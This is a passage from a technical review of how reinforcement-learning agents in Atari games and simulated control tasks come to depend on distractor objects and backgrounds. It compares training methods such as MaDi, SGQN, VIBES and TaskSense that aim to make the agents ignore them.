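| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with a separate image plane for each type of object | 19 | 17 | −5% |
| PPO with a list of objects and positions | 19 | −20 | −98% |
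| SCoBots, which use decision trees over object features | 16 | 17 | +3% |
| People | −15 | −12 | +55% |

Five of the six agents that learned from ordinary images went from winning to losing heavily. Four had been winning comfortably and C51 narrowly. The exception was IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. It also used a larger network in this study. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of correcting for older data, its varied experience and its smoother updates may have helped, but they didn't test these separately, and IMPALA was also a weaker player to begin with.

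The agent given a list of objects received the ball's position as numbers, but its score still fell to the level of random play. Agents therefore probably don't rely on the opponent only because a small, flickering ball is hard to see. Removing the background from the images helped to varying degrees. Agents that saw one of three other kinds of simplified image scored between 3 and 12 against the still opponent.

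The agents in Pong most likely failed because they attended to the wrong object, the opponent's paddle. They could return the ball when that paddle moved normally, and the change affected only the information they got from it. Their goal may well have stayed the same. A further test would be to make the opponent's paddle move with the ball again, but in the opposite direction. If the agents follow it, their own paddle should move away from the ball in a predictable way instead of wandering.

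People improved slightly, but they played poorly in both versions, and their average against the still opponent was only about three points better than that of the failing DQN and PPO agents. The comparison shows only that the change didn't make the game harder for them. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the ordinary game for 15 minutes and always played the variation last, so practice could account for some of the gain. The uncertainty ranges for Pong also overlap widely. The paper gives different totals for the number of participants, between 128 and 160, with at least eight for each of the 15 games.

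### Missing cars, mountains and monkeys

Changes to other games caused a wider mix of failures. The table gives the score in the ordinary game followed by the score in the variation.

| Variation | DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with all the cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders, with the shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
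| StarGunner, without the mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Kangaroo, without monkeys and coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The mountains in StarGunner come closest to a pure distractor because they are part of the scenery. Removing them cut i-DQN's score by more than 80% but hardly affected IMPALA's. PPO's average score also fell by nearly half, but its results varied too much to be sure of the size of the drop. An agent can therefore depend on scenery it doesn't need, and agents trained on the same game can differ greatly in how much they depend on it.

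In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and cars matter only because they knock it back. Crossing should be trivial when the cars are stopped, but DQN and i-DQN no longer got across at all. This looks more like lost skill than a new goal, since the researchers identified nothing else that the agents did well. But the loss is specific to the scene. When the cars stood at the edge of the road instead, PPO could still cross the open road and made 39 crossings, more than in the ordinary game, whereas IMPALA fell to 11.

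Changing an object's colour can also make an agent lose its skill. This happened to DQN in Beylier and colleagues' Breakout experiment when the bricks were recoloured. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when its own boxer turned red. PPO agents that received masks showing the objects' positions but not their colours scored 96 in both versions. This difference shows that the first agent failed because it had trouble recognising the boxer rather than because it didn't know how to fight.

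Kangaroo is the hardest case to interpret. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo at the top of the screen. Without monkeys the route is safe, and people scored five times as much as they did with them, but every agent in the table scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues think that agents had learned to put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue, which would be a case of pursuing the wrong goal. But removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, so an agent that had never learned the route would score zero too. Starting the agents a few steps from the young kangaroo would help distinguish these explanations. Agents that know how to climb but prefer to wait for monkeys would still stay away, while agents that had only failed to learn the route might finish it.

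## Training methods that teach agents to ignore distractors

Minimax-regret training changes which levels an agent practises on. Other methods keep the levels the same but change what the agent's network takes from the picture, which requires a signal that separates the relevant parts from the rest. Researchers have used the agent's reward, predictions of future reward, the agent's control over what it sees, and object labels supplied from outside. Each signal fails in different cases. Most tests of these methods use moving backgrounds, so they provide little evidence about how well the methods handle distractor objects.

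### Learning a mask from reward

Grooten and colleagues define distractions pixel by pixel, and their method, MaDi, puts a small network called the Masker in front of an actor-critic agent. The Masker gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. MaDi multiplies the pixel by that number, so pixels with numbers near 0 are almost black when they reach the actor and the critic. The Masker learns from the critic's loss, which measures the error in the critic's estimates of returns, and it adds only 0.2% to the agent's parameter count.

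If the Masker hides a pixel that the critic needs, the critic's estimates get worse and training makes the pixel visible again. There is less reason to hide a useless pixel, because the critic could learn to give it no weight. Grooten and colleagues therefore add a second copy of each training image, blended half and half with a random photograph. The two images show the same situation and have the same correct return, but their pixel values differ. Dimming the useless pixels removes some of that difference.

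The agents trained on six simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds and were then tested with videos in place of the background and the floor. The table shows average returns.

| | Trained without photographs | Trained with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask added 183 points with the photographs and only 8 without them. According to the paper, the reward alone is enough to learn the masks, but the agent also learns from the photographs that whatever the experimenters lay over the picture doesn't affect the return.

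The method still worked when reward was sparse. In one of the two sparse-reward tasks, catching a ball in a cup, agents with the mask scored 758, compared with 327 for agents without it.

A second ball in Pong would be a harder test for the Masker, which processes one frame at a time and so can't use movement to tell the balls apart. In Beylier and colleagues' greyscale images, the two balls differ only slightly in brightness. If the Masker didn't detect this difference, it would have to dim both balls or neither. The photographs wouldn't help much, since they change both balls in the same way.

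### Training on the agent's own saliency map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2022, take the mask from the critic itself. Their method, SGQN, computes a gradient-based saliency map of the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ and keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. With $M$ as the resulting mask of ones and zeros, the first extra loss is

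$$\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,\,a)\big)^2$$

where $s\odot M$ is the image with all other pixels set to zero. The loss is small if the critic gives the same estimate with and without those other pixels. For the second loss, the agent receives an image blended with a photograph and must predict the mask of the original image. This trains the lower layers to keep track of where the important pixels are when the scene looks different.

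The two losses work much better together than separately. Averaged over five tasks with the harder video backgrounds, plain SAC scored 126. Adding the first loss raised the score to 362, the second to 375, and both to 747. The best competing method scored 468. Grooten and colleagues got weaker results when they ran SGQN on the easier videos, for example 592 on a finger-spinning task where Bertoin and colleagues had reported 956. They describe SGQN as sensitive to the share of pixels it keeps, but don't show that this explains the gap.

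SGQN depends on the early saliency maps being reasonably good. If an agent starts out relying on a distractor, the distractor's pixels enter the mask and the first loss strengthens the agent's dependence on them. For example, a mask made from the saliency maps of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents would leave the opponent's paddle visible, because those agents relied on it as a shortcut.

Keeping a fixed share of pixels is also a problem when objects are small. Users of SGQN often keep the top 2% to 5% of pixels, or 141 to 353 pixels in an 84 by 84 image. That is probably enough to cover both balls in Beylier and colleagues' game, so the mask could keep the unrewarded ball even if that ball scored well below the rewarded one.

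### Comparing similar scenes with different returns

Two scenes that look almost the same but lead to different returns probably differ in something that matters. Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, use this idea to teach an agent where to look:

1. A vision network turns the image into a grid of features. A small "gaze" module then predicts five numbers that describe one oval region, and features far from the region's centre shrink toward zero.
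2. The agent stores up to 100,000 of these grids, each with the return of the episode it came from.
3. For each of 1,024 stored scenes, called anchors, the method finds the 16 most similar scenes. From these it picks one with a higher return than the anchor and one with a lower return.
4. The gaze module moves or reshapes the region so that, seen through it, the anchor resembles the higher-return scene more than the lower-return one.

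The loss in the last step is

$$\max\big(0,\;D(a,+)-D(a,-)+0.5\big)$$

where $D(a,+)$ is the distance from the anchor to the higher-return scene and $D(a,-)$ the distance to the lower-return scene. Suppose the task is to push a block. If the region covers empty table, all three scenes look alike through it, both distances are close to 0 and the loss is about 0.5. If the region covers the block and the distances become 0.1 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0 and the gaze stays where it is.

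The method doesn't account for how much the returns differ. An anchor with a return of 5 can be paired with neighbours at 9 and 4, and training then pulls it toward the neighbour at 9, although 4 is closer. The stored returns also depend on everything else that happened in the episode, including exploration and the agent's skill at the time. These chance effects should average out over many comparisons, but the effect of a distractor that regularly appears with high returns would not, and the gaze could settle on that distractor.

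Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks. Four of the tasks also had a cluttered version, with scattered objects that resembled the relevant ones in shape and colour but had no function. When agents had to push a T-shaped block into position among clutter, those with only the gaze module failed and did worse than those without it. Agents that also compared returns learned the task. They were also the first to reach a 50% success rate at poking a cube with a peg.

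These tests use true distractor objects, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from three training runs, and the paper gives the cluttered results only as learning curves. The clutter was also present during training, so the experiment measures how well agents learn among distractors, not how they react to new ones. Lee and colleagues did not count how often the arm went for the wrong object, so a failed attempt could mean that the agent went for a distractor or that it pushed the right block badly.

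The comparison of returns also depends on the kind of reward. The robot tasks give reward for partial progress, so returns vary a lot. Lee and colleagues warn that the signal weakens when reward is sparse, and it disappears if every episode returns either 1 for success or 0 for failure. A successful anchor then has no neighbour with a higher return and a failed anchor has none with a lower return, so the method can't form any comparisons.

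### Keeping what predicts reward

Instead of comparing returns, an agent can learn a compact description of each situation that keeps only what it needs to predict future rewards. The theory behind this is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. If states fall into groups $G$ of bisimilar states, any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy

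$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)\qquad\text{for all } a \text{ and } G$$

An agent stands one step away from a locked chest, holding the key in one state but not in the other. No action brings an immediate reward in either state, but if the agent steps forward and tries the lock, it earns 1 with the key and 0 without it. Because these later rewards differ, the two states are not bisimilar, and a good description must record whether the agent has the key. If the states differ only in the picture on the wall behind the chest, the same actions bring the same rewards, now and later, so the description can leave the picture out.

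Bisimulation is stricter than Jong and Stone's policy irrelevance about what a state representation can leave out. It requires the representation to include even a lamp that gives the agent reward at random, because the lamp affects the reward.

In principle, the key separates the two states however rare the reward is, and even if the chest is a thousand steps away, but this is hard to learn from data. If the agent has never opened the chest, every state it has visited gives a reward of 0 and leads to other states that do the same. A network that gives all these states the same description meets both conditions on that data, but the description omits the key. Even after the agent finds the reward, training does little to make the network record anything, because if a reward of 1 arrives once in 10,000 steps, a model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of only 0.0001.

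Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, built an agent called VIBES on this principle. An encoder compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, the latent state. One network predicts the reward from the latent state and the action. A second, the dynamics model, predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A third, the adversary, makes the same prediction from the full history. Training the encoder and the first two networks maximises the sum over time of

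$$\log\frac{p_{\text{dynamics}}(\text{next latent state})}{p_{\text{adversary}}(\text{next latent state})}+\log p(\text{reward})$$

Suppose the encoder records the key only when the agent reaches the chest, where the reward depends on it. The adversary is given the moment the agent picked up the key, so it can predict the latent state at the chest. The dynamics model can't, because the latent state one step earlier contains no information about the key. If the agent has the key half the time, the dynamics model is right with probability 0.5 and the adversary with probability 1, so the first term is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. The encoder can raise this to zero by recording the key one step earlier, and the same argument then applies to the step before that.

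This objective does not penalise extra information, so an encoder that kept everything in its input would also satisfy it. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this. They add a little noise to the latent state and rely on its limited capacity to exclude distractors, but their theorems do not cover this step.

VIBES was tested on the Distracting Control Suite, which changes the images in standard simulated control tasks but leaves the tasks themselves the same. Natural videos play behind the agent, the agent's body changes colour, and the camera moves. The table shows average returns over five training runs, tested with background videos the agents had not seen in training. DreamerV3 is a widely used agent whose world model learns by reconstructing the image, and HRSSM is an earlier method that also uses bisimulation.

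| Agent | Average over six tasks | Reacher task |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 |
| VIBES trained to reconstruct the image instead | 417 | 360 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |

VIBES had the highest average score of the eleven methods compared and did best on four of the six tasks. Using bisimulation does not guarantee a high score, since DBC, which is also based on it, had the lowest average, 68.

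In the reacher task, an arm must reach a goal that appears in a random place. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods fail here because they focus on what the agent's actions affect, and no action moves the goal. VIBES has to keep information about the goal because the goal determines the reward. Removing the adversary barely changes VIBES's score, so the adversary can't be preserving that information.

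In a second experiment, an agent performed well despite encoding a lot of irrelevant information. Freed and colleagues trained agents to control a robot arm in front of photographed rooms, then checked which images had the most similar latent states. In a cube-lifting task, 41% of DreamerV3's nearest neighbours showed the same room, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. Yet DreamerV3 scored 607 and VIBES 562, a difference well within the variation between runs. DreamerV3 had about three times as many parameters, and a much smaller version of it scored only 435. A large network may have enough capacity to represent both the background and the task, so that encoding the background does little harm to its performance.

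A latent state that keeps only what predicts the current reward becomes a disadvantage when the reward changes. If the unrewarded ball in Pong began to carry reward, an encoder that had learned to leave it out would have to learn to represent it again. Freed and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### Keeping what reveals the agent's actions

An agent can also learn what it controls without any reward, by inferring which action it took between two successive images. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) uses this to filter the image before DreamerV3 encodes it. The method divides the 64 by 64 image into an 8 by 8 grid of cells. The agent predicts how much attention to give each cell from its latent state at the previous step, and it darkens the cells with low attention. The world model reconstructs only this darkened image, so it does not need to store the rest.

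A small penalty on total attention encourages the agent to darken as much of the image as it can. Because this penalty alone could lead the agent to black out everything, another network has to infer the last action from the change between two successive encoded images, which is possible only if the moving parts of the agent's body stay visible. In a running task with a simulated cheetah, attention settled on the legs, but it spread over the image when the action-inference loss was removed.

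The table shows the reported average returns over five runs.

| Task | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, distracting | DreamerV3, distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swing-up | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah, run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper, hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
| Walker, stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker, walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker, run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
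| Average | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

With distractions, TaskSense scored on average 93 points higher than DreamerV3. Nearly all of that gain came from three tasks, and both agents more or less failed the cartpole and hopper tasks. Without distractions, TaskSense averaged 69 points lower than DreamerV3. It scored a third less on the walker's running task, although Islam and Huber describe the two agents as matched when there are no distractions.

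TaskSense also did better at that running task with distractions than without them. Random backgrounds may have helped training, or the runs may vary a lot. It is hard to tell because the table gives no ranges.

Islam and Huber used a modified Distracting Control Suite. They did not vary the camera or the body colours, and they showed a new background image at every step instead of playing a video. DreamerV3's scores in their study are therefore not comparable with those in Freed and colleagues' study.

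The action signal fails when an object matters but the agent can't influence it. In a version of Pong where the ball passes straight through the agent's paddle, the agent might earn a point whenever the paddle is level with the ball. Every reward would then depend on the ball's position, but the agent couldn't change its path. The ball's motion would reveal little about how the paddle just moved, so the action-inference loss would do little to train the agent to attend to the ball. The goal in the reacher task is a similar object, and none of TaskSense's six tasks includes one like it. The reward still has some influence on what TaskSense attends to, but Islam and Huber added the action signal because they considered that influence unreliable.

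The opposite error is to keep an object that the agent can influence but doesn't need, such as the unrewarded ball in Beylier and colleagues' game or the agent's own shadow. Both carry information about what the agent just did. Liu and colleagues' interventional masks also select for what the agent can control, so they have both weaknesses. Islam and Huber say that they treat what is relevant for control as relevant for the task, and that the two can differ.

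### Masking everything except labelled objects

The last approach filters the agent's input instead of relying on the agent to learn what is relevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) uses software to locate the objects in each Atari frame and blacks out everything else before the image reaches a PPO agent. One version of this mask keeps the objects' appearance, another replaces each object with a plain white box, and others also mark each object's type.

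The agents trained on the ordinary games and were tested on altered versions from HackAtari. The table gives the score in the ordinary game followed by the score in the altered one, over three training runs.

| Change | Whole image | Objects only | White boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, both boxers recoloured | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
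| River Raid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Pong, opponent stands still while the ball flies away from it | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge of the screen | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| River Raid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |

New colours barely affected agents that saw objects as white boxes, because the boxes carry no colour. Agents that saw the objects' real appearance still lost some of their score when the objects changed colour. The masks didn't reliably help when the rules changed. In Freeway, the stopped cars stood at the edge of the screen and left the road clear, yet both kinds of masked agent failed to cross, and agents that saw whole images scored only 7. With the scenery removed, the masked agents still depended on the way the cars normally move.

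In River Raid, the mask hides something important. The player flies a jet along a river, but the software treats the river as background and removes it. This did not lower the agents' scores in the ordinary game, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. On a river with a different course, they lost nearly two thirds of their score, while agents that could see the river lost about 15%. Someone who tested the agents only on the training game could have concluded that the river was irrelevant.

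Labeling objects by type can also mislead agents. In the maze game Amidar, the experimenters replaced the enemies' image with that of a pig and changed nothing else. The score of agents that received a separate image plane for each type of object fell from 526 to 108, while agents that received whole images scored about the same as before. The pigs may have appeared on a plane that the first group had not learned to treat as dangerous.

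Even an accurate mask removes only the background. It keeps the opponent's paddle in Pong and would keep both balls in Beylier and colleagues' version, so the good result against the still opponent is surprising. Blüml and colleagues suggest that removing the background makes it easier for a convolutional network to rely on the ball, the object next to its own paddle. They add that the benefit is inconsistent across games.

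### Moving backgrounds are a different test

A method that copes with moving backgrounds may still fail with distractor objects. A background video fills the space around the agent and usually looks nothing like the agent or its target. A network can learn to ignore the video by discounting photographic texture, without having to tell two similar objects apart. MaDi and SGQN make this easier by blending photographs into the training images, since the test videos show natural scenes.

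A distractor object can share the target's colour, shape and way of moving, so the agent has to learn which of two similar objects carries reward. The neural networks in Fuhrer and colleagues' three-ball task had more trouble with an irrelevant object when it shared a colour or shape with the balls. Unlike a background, a distractor object can also physically obstruct the agent. The best policy then depends on where the object is, and a mask that removed it completely would hurt the agent's performance.

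An agent that has learned to ignore distractor objects may still fail when the background moves. Lee and colleagues' agents learned to work among similar objects on a table, but a video playing behind the table would change the features that the gaze module uses to decide where to look.

Researchers could measure both abilities by training agents with each method in four versions of the same task: plain, with a moving background, with an unrewarded copy of the target, and with both. A final test would make the agent choose between the target and its copy, as Beylier and colleagues did with the two balls. If a method removes backgrounds but can't tell the objects apart, the agent would keep its score when the background moves but still go to the wrong object.
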